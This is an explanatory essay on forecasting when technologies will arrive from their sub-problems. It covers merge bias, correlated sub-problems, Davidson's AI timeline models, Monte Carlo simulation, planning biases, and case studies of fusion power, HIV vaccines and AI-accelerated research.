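Merge bias is easiest to see with a fixed deadline. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives an example in *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* of a project that can't finish until its electrical and plumbing tests are both complete. If each test independently has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a heating test with the same 60% chance lowers it to 22%. The project will probably be late even though each contractor can truthfully report that their own test will probably be on time.

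GAO also describes the schedule for the Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter. In February 2011 the schedule had 3,920 activities left, yet a programme review two months earlier had identified only one risk, that a test or installation phase might fail. The shipbuilder was most worried about the preliminary delivery milestone, which was already five days behind schedule and had 57 preceding activities converging on it. Nobody had analysed the combined risk, because the contract didn't require it.

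Even with very reliable paths, that milestone would have had a large risk of delay. If each of the 57 paths independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them were on time would be 56%. At 95% each, it would be 5%. Technology forecasts usually list fewer sub-problems than that, but researchers rarely have a 95% chance of solving a given one by a chosen date.

### When sub-problems share a cause

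All of these products assume that the sub-problems are independent, meaning that progress on one doesn't change the probability of solving the others. This is often false. Three sub-problems may all depend on the same improved material, the same mathematical idea, or the same budget.

In the extreme case, one breakthrough would solve all three parallel sub-problems at once. There is then really only one sub-problem, and the mean wait falls from 36.7 years back to 20. For a case in between, suppose a shared breakthrough has a 2.5% hazard, and each sub-problem also has a 2.5% hazard of a separate solution. Each still has a total hazard of 5%, so a forecaster looking at them one at a time would notice no difference. The combined forecasts change a lot:

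| | Independent | Half the hazard shared | One shared breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait if all three are needed | 36.7 years | 30 years | 20 years |
| Chance of having all three by year 20 | 25% | 43% | 63% |
| Mean wait if any one is enough | 6.7 years | 10 years | 20 years |

When a shared cause affects how long the sub-problems take, the expected arrival date is earlier than if they were independent for a technology that needs all of them solved, and later for one with several alternative routes. For example, three laboratories trying different reactor designs reduce the risk of delay much less than they seem to if all three designs need the same magnet.

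When steps happen in sequence, correlation between their durations widens the spread of the total time but leaves the mean unchanged. If three steps averaging 20 years each always took the same time as one another, the mean total would still be 60 years. But the spread would be 132 years, compared with 84 for independent steps, and the chance of finishing by year 20 would be 28% instead of 8%. The spread is wider because steps that share a cause tend to be quick or slow together, so a quick step makes up for a slow one less often.

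Task times in real projects seem to share causes. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, propose multiplying every task time in a project by one common factor, which reflects how productive the project is or how biased its estimates were. They used the total time spent on all tasks in two groups of completed projects to test the usual assumption that task times are independent. In a group of five, two totals fell below the 1st percentile of the predicted range and one fell above the 99th, which would be very unlikely if the tasks were independent. In a group of nine, eight would have missed a date that PERT gave a 90% chance of meeting. They attribute this mainly to consistently optimistic estimates and only partly to the independence assumption. These projects consisted of known tasks, so they are weak evidence about how strongly unsolved research problems are correlated.

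### Requirements that researchers may already have met

Davidson applied the parallel structure to human-level AI, in case it depends on several separate capabilities or breakthroughs. In this "conjunctive" model, each requirement follows the formula Davidson had used for the whole technology, starting in 1956, and the chance of having met all of them is the product of their individual chances. This makes success in the early years much less likely, but it raised the forecast probability of success between 2021 and 2036 from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

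Part of the reason is that Davidson held the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, at about 25%. For two requirements to have a 25% chance of both being complete by then, each needs a 50% chance, so the first-trial probability for each has to rise from 1/300 to about 1/101. Adding requirements then only changes when the 25% falls:

| Chance of human-level AI | One requirement | Two | A hundred |
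|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years of 1956 | 3% | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| Within 64 years (by 2020) | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| Within 100 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| From 2021 to 2036, after failure up to 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

With more requirements, less of the 25% falls in past years and more in the years ahead. If the forecaster instead kept 1/300 for each of two requirements, the chance of arrival between 2021 and 2036 would fall to about 1.4%.

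Davidson fixed the 100-year figure because past technologies probably needed several breakthroughs too. A first-trial probability taken from their record already includes that delay, so lowering it for each requirement would count the delay twice. This reasoning is fair, and it applies to anyone who combines a reference class with a list of sub-problems. But fixing the chance over 500 years instead of 100 keeps the early probabilities low for longer, and can lower the 2036 forecast if the 500-year chance is small enough.

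The model also assumes that at least one requirement was still unmet in 2020, but doesn't specify how many. With two requirements, this implies a 56% chance that researchers had already met one of them. The chance of meeting whatever remained by 2036 would be 8.9% if one requirement was unmet and 0.8% if both were. The 5.4% is a weighted average of these, so it is the wrong figure for a forecaster who knows that both requirements are unmet.

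Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps one after another and can finish at most one a year. The effects were similar but stronger. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stayed below that of the single-problem model for about 50 years and then overtook it. This model also treated the number of remaining steps as unknown and allowed that there might be only one.

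Both models treat the requirements as independent, so quick success with some of them is no reason for optimism about the rest. Davidson considered this assumption fairly unrealistic, but noted that the conjunctive model is an improvement as long as two of the requirements are roughly independent.

### Running a Monte Carlo simulation

Real networks mix all these structures, and the short formulas soon stop working. Möhring cites results by Jane Hagstrom showing that an efficient exact method for general networks is very unlikely to exist. Forecasters therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they play out the project many times with random draws and count the results. When Van Slyke proposed this for PERT, a network of 200 tasks took up to 20 minutes on a large computer, but an ordinary laptop can now do it in seconds.

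Suppose a technology needs solutions to two sub-problems, A and B, followed by ten years of construction. A has one known route, with a 5% hazard. B has two alternative routes with a 5% hazard each. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw the network, marking what must come first, what can run in parallel and where there are alternatives. It helps to ask several people. According to GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis*, the executive in charge of building a medical centre in Las Vegas listed 22 risks, and interviews with 14 experts added 11 more. A sub-problem that nobody has thought of will be missing from every run.
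2. Give each sub-problem a distribution of waiting times, including any chance that it is impossible. Ballesteros-Pérez argues that the exact shape hardly matters once the mean and variance are right, but that applies to projects with many tasks in sequence, where the shapes average out. With only a few sub-problems, the shape can still move the late percentiles by years.
3. Add any shared causes. If one breakthrough would solve both A and B, draw its date once in each run and apply it to both.
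4. Draw a random wait for every route. One run might give 13 years for A, and 41 and 9 for the two routes to B.
5. Apply the rules for the network. B takes the faster route, 9 years. Construction waits for the slower of A and B, which is A at 13 years, so the technology arrives in year 23. If a necessary sub-problem turns out to be impossible, record the run as "never".
6. Repeat this about 10,000 times. Van Slyke calculated that this many runs will estimate any probability to within one percentage point, 95% of the time. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, and no number of runs will correct a bad estimate in step 2.
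7. If the clock started in the past, discard every run that contradicts what has happened since, such as one in which researchers solved A ten years ago when it is still open.
8. Sort the remaining dates and read off the curve. The share of runs that finish by a given year is the chance of arrival by that year.

In this example, the median arrival date is year 28 and the mean is year 33, with a spread from year 15 to year 58. The chance of arrival by year 20 is 25%. A planner who used only the averages would add 20 years for A to 10 years of construction and report year 30, without showing how uncertain that estimate is.

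Each run also shows which sub-problem held up construction. Van Slyke called the share of runs in which a task lies on the longest path its "criticality index". Here it is about 67% for A and 33% for B, whereas PERT would put only A on the critical path. These shares help in deciding which sub-problem to fund, but the decision also depends on how much the money would speed up each one.

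## Errors in listing and judging sub-problems

Forecasters can list the wrong sub-problems or misjudge the ones they list. Their date will be too early if they don't allow for obstacles that nobody has found yet, or if they expect the known ones to be solved without setbacks. It will be too late if they multiply many cautious probabilities together or overlook other routes to the same goal.

### Sub-problems that researchers find only by working

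On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. Her statement, which the health official McGinnis (1984) soon sent to colleagues, also described a way to mass-produce the virus and a blood test for it. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". The science journalist Judith Randal doubted this at the time, according to MIT Technology Review.

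Taken literally, the forecast was off by only about a year. The first small trial in people began in 1987, according to the review *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*. But a vaccine can be ready for testing long before anyone has one that works. In a later account quoted by National History Day, Heckler remembered the question as when a vaccine would be available. The two-year answer came from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had led the research, and Heckler admitted it was "totally incorrect".

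Researchers discovered many of the remaining obstacles only by trying to make HIV vaccines. Early candidates contained a laboratory-made version of the virus's envelope protein, an approach that had worked against hepatitis B. They failed because HIV mutates so fast that millions of strains circulate at once, according to a Polish news report, Interia's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało*. The first large trial, which ended in 2003, showed that antibodies could bind to the envelope protein without protecting anyone.

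Another vaccine used a modified cold virus to carry HIV genes into the body and train immune cells to attack infected cells. Its trial stopped in 2007 after monitors found signs that the vaccine was raising the risk of infection in some men, according to Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*. The review *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* attributes this risk to some participants' existing immunity to the cold virus.

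A trial in Thailand then reported 31% fewer infections in 2009, too weak a result to bring the vaccine to market. When researchers adapted the vaccine for South Africa, it didn't work at all. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) attributes the failure to a new adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The response was stronger overall but less focused on the part of the virus that seemed to matter. Researchers had also changed the target strain and added booster doses, so the adjuvant may not be the whole explanation.

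Much current HIV vaccine research aims to make the body produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains. In July 2026 the South African research centre CAPRISA (2026) announced the results of a trial that gave young women two such antibodies directly. Kumwenda (2026), in *The State of HIV Prevention*, reports that the injections were safe but didn't reduce infections, and that the local viruses were unexpectedly resistant.

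Forty-two years after the announcement, there is still no usable HIV vaccine. The head of the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative told reporters that an effective one was on the horizon, while Kumwenda warned that recent progress doesn't mean one will arrive soon. One promising new design produced protective antibody levels in a single monkey. Another is due to be tested in 96 people in 2027, mainly for safety.

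A forecaster can allow for undiscovered sub-problems without knowing what they are. Suppose that each solved sub-problem has a 50% chance of revealing another. Each one on the original list then leads to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ sub-problems on average, counting itself, so three become six. In general, if the chance of revealing another is $r$, a list of $n$ grows to an average of

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

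If the sub-problems are solved one after another and each takes 20 years on average, the expected wait rises from 60 years to 120. With the constant 5% hazard used earlier, the median doubles from year 53 to year 107, and the chance of arrival by year 20 falls from 8% to 1.4%. The original list of three has a 1 in 8 chance of being complete.

The expected wait is sensitive to $r$. It is 75 years if a solution has a 20% chance of revealing another sub-problem, and 300 years if the chance is 80%. The best evidence for $r$ is how often past solutions in the same or similar fields have exposed a new obstacle. HIV would be a poor guide to the average technology, since people remember it partly because the forecast went so badly.

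### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long known tasks will take. The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked Canadian university students to predict when they would finish various tasks, then recorded when they did.

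| Task | Predicted (average) | Actual (average) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 42.5% |
| Computer assignment, no prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% |
| Computer assignment, after recalling past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38.1% |
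| Computer assignment, after linking past work to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60.0% |

The averages for the theses and weekly tasks leave out work that students hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the real delays were longer. The students were about 70 to 74% confident of finishing the weekly tasks on time, so they weren't just stating hopes.

Students predicted they would take an average of 48.6 days to finish their theses if everything went as poorly as possible, but fewer than half finished by the date they gave. An engineer who estimated PERT's pessimistic times the same way would make the range far too narrow.

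When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Recalling past assignments had little effect on the predictions. The optimism disappeared only when students also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. Even then, their predictions missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students given no prompt, but were too late about as often as too early. Correcting for the planning fallacy therefore moves a forecast later, but gives no reason to narrow its spread.

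These were short, familiar tasks, although *Backward planning* describes later research that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. The bias may not apply to outsiders, because observers in another of the 1994 experiments overestimated how long somebody else would take to finish. A funder may therefore overestimate how long a project will take even when its own researchers underestimate it.

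### Multiplying too many cautious probabilities

Pessimism can also come from breaking a forecast into steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

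Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* identifies several mistakes behind it. One is to judge each stage only by what is known today. The probability for the fifth stage should assume that the candidate has already passed the first four, and such a candidate is probably stronger than anyone had thought.

The same thing happens with technologies. Suppose one needs solutions to six sub-problems by 2050, and everything depends on whether its basic approach is sound. If it is, researchers have a 90% chance of solving each sub-problem in time. If it isn't, they have a 10% chance. With even odds on the approach, each sub-problem has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But solving the first is strong evidence that the approach is sound, so the others become much more likely:

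$$0.50\times0.82\times0.89\times0.90\times0.90\times0.90\approx 0.27$$

The true chance is about 27%, or 17 times as high.

Another mistake is to avoid extreme probabilities. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 60%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step will get 11% instead. A sceptic can push the answer lower by listing more steps.

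Forecasters may also treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the final stage. Similarly, someone who assumed in 1984 that preventing HIV required a vaccine would have missed lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year. Kumwenda reports that nobody taking it in a follow-up study acquired HIV. Lenacapavir isn't a vaccine, and Kumwenda argues that people who can't keep returning for injections still need one, but a funder whose test is whether a product can prevent infection would conclude that the technology has arrived.

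Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use this style of reasoning. The probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so any error must come from the list or the numbers. Writing both down lets someone else see that a step is optional or that 50% should be 90%, which is much harder with a single overall guess. People also make the opposite mistake of believing a detailed story without multiplying the chances of its parts.

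Arbital notes that even people who know the rule adjust less when they imagine the early steps succeeding than they would if they saw those steps succeed. It may help to estimate the shared cause directly, as in the example above, instead of guessing five conditional probabilities.

Listing alternative routes can create the reverse problem and make success look too likely, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 2%, the chance that at least one works is 18%.

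### Splitting an event changes its judged probability

Even when the arithmetic is right, the way a forecaster describes an event can change how likely it seems. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one of their experiments, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

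One possible explanation was that people took the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had each person take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, so it couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Tversky and Koehler also found that splitting the alternative to an event into specific possibilities makes the event itself seem less likely. For example, "the reactor won't work by 2050" will usually seem more likely if the forecaster spells out that the walls could fail, the fuel could run short or the money could run out. Listing several reactor designs that might succeed should have the opposite effect. But later experiments found that listing unusual examples can lower the judged probability of the whole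 category. Forecasters still have good reason to describe success and failure in similar detail. A forecaster who estimates the chance of arrival in each decade separately should also check that the answers, including "never", add up to 100%.

### When one sub-problem carries most of the difficulty

Even with a good list, counting the sub-problems solved can be a misleading measure of progress. Cotton-Barratt warns that essentially all of a question's difficulty may lie in one part, in which case progress on the other parts helps very little. Suppose three sub-problems will need 1, 10 and 100 units of effort. Researchers who have solved the two easier ones have finished two thirds of the list but only about 10% of the work. Differences this large are quite possible when nobody knows even the order of magnitude of each sub-problem's difficulty.

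Researchers also tend to finish the easy parts first, so the time those took is a poor guide to the rest. In 1984 Heckler could point to the virus, the production method and the blood test, and described the work as only two or three rings from the bull's-eye, but almost all the difficulty of making a vaccine was still ahead. Counting sub-problems can also overstate the remaining work, if researchers have already solved the hardest one and a long list of routine ones remains.

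### Comparing the whole with the parts

Estimates built from sub-problems can be wrong in either direction, so a forecaster should also estimate the arrival date from the project as a whole and explain any difference between the two. The whole-project estimate should come first, before the details of the plan can influence it. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took, while ignoring everything special about this one. If there are no good comparisons, the forecaster can use the time elapsed so far. The second estimate uses the list of sub-problems and includes conditional probabilities, alternative routes and an allowance for undiscovered obstacles.

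If the estimate built from sub-problems gives an earlier date than the comparison cases do, the likely causes are missing sub-problems and optimism about the known ones. If it gives a later date, the forecaster should look for overlooked routes and for probabilities multiplied as if they were independent. The comparison cases may also have been poorly chosen, or the technology may really differ from them, in which case the forecaster should be able to say how.

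Suppose people have pursued a technology for 70 years, and it has three known sub-problems that teams can work on in parallel, each with a 5% annual hazard of being solved. The elapsed-time formula gives a median arrival 70 years from now, while the estimate based on the sub-problems gives 32 years. If each solved sub-problem has a 50% chance of revealing another, the second median rises to 63 years, which would explain most of the gap. But the forecaster needs separate evidence for the 50%, such as the field's own record, because choosing it to close the gap would make the second estimate merely reproduce the first.

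The two curves still differ at both ends:

| | From elapsed time | From the parts, with undiscovered sub-problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 20 years | 22% | 6% |
| Median | year 70 | year 63 |
| 90% chance reached | year 630 | year 135 |

The estimate built from the sub-problems is more believable for the next 20 years, because the elapsed-time formula doesn't account for the three sub-problems that are still open. But that estimate is probably too confident about the distant future, because it treats the 5% hazards as known when they are guesses. A reasonable combined forecast would give the technology close to a 6% chance of arriving in the first 20 years and much more than a 10% chance of taking longer than 135 years.

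## From effort still needed to a calendar date

To turn an estimate of the effort still needed into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how much effort people will put in each year. If $G(z)$ is the chance that a problem needs a total effort of at most $z$, and $z(t)$ is the total effort people will have spent $t$ years from now, then the chance of arrival within $t$ years is $G(z(t))$. A mistake about future budgets therefore shifts the forecast date, just as a mistake about difficulty does.

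### When effort grows steadily

Cotton-Barratt works out the case where difficulty is log-uniform and effort grows by a constant fraction $f$ each year. Let $z$ be the total effort so far and $y$ the upper bound on difficulty. After $t$ years the total has grown to $z(1+f)^t$, so the chance of success by then is

$$F(t)=\frac{\log\left((1+f)^t\right)}{\log(y/z)}=\frac{t}{N},\qquad N=\frac{\log(y/z)}{\log(1+f)}$$

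Each year until year $N$ adds the same probability, $1/N$, because each doubling of total effort is equally likely to contain the solution and, under steady growth, takes the same number of years. If there is only a chance $p$ that the problem is solvable within the upper bound, each year adds $p/N$ instead.

Suppose the upper bound is 100 times the effort so far:

| | Effort grows 5% a year | Effort grows 20% a year |
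|---|---|---|
| Years to reach the upper bound | 94 | 25 |
| Probability added each year | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% chance reached | year 9 | year 2.5 |
| Median | year 47 | year 13 |
| 90% chance reached | year 85 | year 23 |

This constant yearly chance is the probability, as judged today, that the technology arrives in a particular year. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a year given that the technology has not arrived earlier, rises as years of failure rule out more of the range. With 5% growth, it starts at 1.1%, reaches 2.1% after 47 years, and keeps climbing until the upper bound.

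The forecast is less sensitive to that bound than to the growth rate. Raising the bound from 100 times the effort so far to 10,000 times only halves the yearly chance, while cutting growth from 20% to 5% reduces it by almost three quarters.

Whether growth continues matters even more. After a long period of 5% growth, the total effort so far is about 21 times the last year's effort. If funders then held spending flat, the chance of success next year would still be about 1%, but the median arrival would move from year 47 to year 189. Fast growth has to stop eventually, since 25 years at 20% would turn $1 billion a year into about $100 billion. Davidson allowed for this by assuming the number of AI researchers would grow 11% a year until 2036 and 4% a year after that. With an upper bound of 100 times, such a slowdown would eventually cut the yearly chance from 2.3% to 0.9%.

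Uncertainty about growth also widens the spread. If 5% and 20% growth are equally likely, the median is year 20 and the spread is 72 years, from year 4 to year 76. Someone certain of 20% growth would have a spread of only 20 years.

### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion planners once published dates that depended explicitly on the budget. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding paths to a demonstration power plant:

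| Funding path | Demonstration plant operating | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | none given |
| Moderately expanding | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate path would have cost more in total than the accelerated one, because the laboratories would have had to run for twelve more years. On the aggressive path, the planners' dates for a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic design they considered most promising, ranged from 1995 to 2005 depending on how the experiments went. If results were poor, they gave no date and planned to reassess in 1982.

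Figures in Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* imply that magnetic fusion received about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars from 1978 to 1998, or 30% of what the aggressive path required. In 1995, when annual spending under that path would have peaked at just over $1 billion, the programme got about $166 million.

According to Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending, but the government never carried it out. The United States built no major new machine after the test reactor it had begun in the 1970s. In 1990, a review panel set a new target of 2025 and assumed that the budget would nearly double by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget by a third that year and told the energy department to stop working to a schedule.

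Many fusion researchers conclude that fusion is late because governments didn't pay for it. Paz-Soldan argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that funding was at a "sub-critical level" for much of the time. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so both have reasons to favour this explanation. But the planners warned in advance that low funding might never produce a fusion plant, so the lack of one in 1998 doesn't contradict them.

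It doesn't vindicate their cost estimate either. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, measured in working years. If that share had held, and work cost about as much elsewhere, the world would have spent nearly $14 billion by 1998. That is close to the full cost of the aggressive path, and no country was near a demonstration plant. (Several national programmes had shared the money, though, and none had bought the later machines in the sequence.)

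The 1976 list of things to develop included materials, tritium processing and the "blanket" that surrounds the fuel and captures its energy. The US energy department still names all three among the six main challenges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). Private investors put nearly $9 billion into fusion between 2021 and 2025, but that is less than $3 billion in 1978 dollars.

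Slow scientific progress is a poor explanation of the cuts to US fusion funding in the 1980s and 1990s. *Reflections on Fusion's History* attributes every sharp rise in that funding over three decades, and the downturns as well, to outside events, with scientific progress bringing small gains at best. Someone forecasting the date of fusion in 1976 would therefore have had to forecast the price of oil. Slow progress may explain the low spending on recent commercialisation programmes, which energy department officials told GAO was largely due to the technology's immaturity.

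A rough calculation helps to weigh the two explanations. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 had thought the work could cost anywhere between a tenth of and ten times the planners' estimate of $15.5 billion, with a log-uniform distribution. Full funding would then have given only a 50% chance of a plant by 1998, and the 30% of the budget actually spent would have given a 24% chance. On these assumptions, underfunding roughly halved the chance of success. But failure was likely at that level of spending, so it is weak evidence about whether the planners had underestimated the difficulty.

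### What money cannot compress

On the plan's faster paths, extra money also saves less and less time. Moving from the accelerated path to maximum effort would have added $5.4 billion, or 36%, to the cost and saved about three years. Even with unlimited priority, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration expected to cut construction times only to "a practical minimum".

The main obstacle was that each machine depended on the one before. On the aggressive path, builders would have worked on a prototype reactor from 1979 to 1985, an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, and then a demonstration plant until 1998. Doubling the number of physicists would not have removed the wait for results from each machine. The planners noted that starting each machine before the previous one had proved the design would bring earlier dates for the same money, but with a higher risk of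 failure.

Clinical trials have similar limits. To find out whether a vaccine prevents infection, researchers have to wait until enough people in the comparison group become infected. Recruiting more volunteers shortens that wait, but researchers still need five years to find out whether protection lasts five years, whatever the size of the trial.

Licensing can hold up a technology that already works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster says AI capabilities build up faster than they are put to use, because companies have to deal with one city's regulations after another.

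If a technology needs $I$ years of fixed delays and $C$ years of research, and the two can't overlap, research that goes $s$ times faster brings the total wait to

$$I+\frac{C}{s}$$

Suppose 8 years of a 20-year wait are fixed:

| Pace of research | Total wait |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 years |
| Twice as fast | 14 years |
| Ten times as fast | 9.2 years |
| A hundred times as fast | 8.1 years |

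The first doubling saves six years, but going from ten times to a hundred times saves only one. A forecaster who divided the whole 20 years by ten would expect the technology in year 2, more than seven years too early.

Faster research can also narrow the spread. Suppose the research has a constant hazard and takes 12 years on average, and other delays add a fixed 8 years. The spread is then about 26 years. If research goes ten times faster, the spread falls to less than 3 years, because most of the remaining wait is the fixed 8 years. In practice, the forecaster would also be unsure how much faster the research will go and how long the other delays will last.

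### AI and the pace of research

AI is now changing the pace of research, most visibly in mathematics. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude for about six weeks and announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and specialists confirmed it the next day. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. AI also helped to solve another in 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

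Few people had expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) asked 339 experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, so one early proof doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. But the forecasts of a Riemann proof in 2035 were also too late. Even a weaker result, which an OpenAI model proved in October, had seemed out of reach in his lifetime, the mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times. These forecasts all erred in the same direction, probably because the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

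Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, sets a stricter test and is still open. Its 17 forecasters give a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann result doesn't yet count because Alpöge steered Claude towards certain approaches and released the proof as code. The Clay Institute also waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding the prize, and AI can't shorten that wait even if it cuts the search for a proof to weeks.

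Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, and other research has sped up less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

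Doubling the success rate doesn't double the pace of research. Even if agents took over 46% of all research work and nobody had to check it, people would still have to do the other 54%, limiting the pace to about 1.9 times its old level. Research could go faster if agents also did useful work that nobody would otherwise do, such as trying many more experiments. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the tasks hardest to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

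AI should therefore speed up a sub-problem most when researchers can do the work on a computer and check the answer quickly. Proofs, software and much of the design of a fusion plant fit this description well. AI should speed up work on the plant's wall materials less, because engineers ultimately need to see how a sample holds up under years of radiation. It could still reduce the number of failed rounds of testing by choosing better samples.

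Under Cotton-Barratt's model, a sudden increase in effort should raise the yearly chance of success sharply at first and by less later. For the earlier problem, whose upper bound is 100 times the effort so far, effort growing 5% a year gives about a 1% chance of success in the next year and a median of year 47. If AI makes each year's work worth ten times as much, and growth then continues at 5%, that chance rises to 9% and the median moves to year 13. By the tenth year, the probability added per year has fallen to 2.4%, because the first few years have already covered much of the range. If this happened with many open problems at once, there would be a burst of solutions followed by a slowdown. The hundreds of mathematical problems solved with AI since September 2026 could be the start of such a burst, in which case extrapolating the autumn's rate would be a mistake. But if AI keeps improving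 quickly, effective effort will keep jumping and the slowdown may not come for some time.

AI also makes the dates of different sub-problems correlated, even when they have nothing else in common. If AI becomes much better at research, it could speed up work on a reactor's magnets and on its control software together, and if progress in AI stalls, neither gets the benefit. Suppose a technology needs solutions to three sub-problems that teams can pursue in parallel. Each takes 20 years on average at the present pace and 2 years if AI makes research ten times faster, and the chance of that is 50%. A forecaster who applies the 50% to each sub-problem separately gets a very different answer from one who applies it once to all three:

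| | AI speeds up all three or none | Separate 50% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| All three solved within 10 years | 52% | 33% |
| None solved within 10 years | 11% | 3% |
| Median date for having all three | year 8.5 | year 18 |

A Monte Carlo simulation should treat the pace of AI progress as another shared cause and draw it once per run. The draw should have a large effect on software, a smaller one on materials testing, and none on the fixed delays. Forecasts of other technologies should use the same draw. If a funder backs fusion, a vaccine and a new battery, the three bets are not fully independent, because all three arrival dates now depend partly on how quickly AI improves.

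## How dated forecasts of technologies have turned out

Fusion power is a good first test of how far to trust dated forecasts, because people have been making them about it for decades. In February 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, which points to some time between 1993 and 2003. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints his forecast. In 2010 the director of the US National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, said its design could deliver "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

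### What still stands between fusion and the grid

The International Energy Agency estimates that governments have spent around $100 billion on fusion research since the mid-1970s. It still places the leading designs at level 3 on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 9 is a product sold with guarantees. *Collaboration critical as fusion developers push toward MW-scale pilots* (Jones, 2026) lists the five milestones that the agency says remain. The first concerns energy gain ($Q$), the energy a fusion reaction releases divided by the energy that goes into the fuel.

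| Sub-problem | What a power plant needs | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gain | $Q$ of about 10, reliably | Magnetic machines have reached 0.67. Lasers have passed 1, but only in single shots |
| Tritium supply | A plant that makes and recovers its own fuel | Nobody has done this at the necessary rate |
| Materials | Parts that survive years of neutron bombardment | Still in development |
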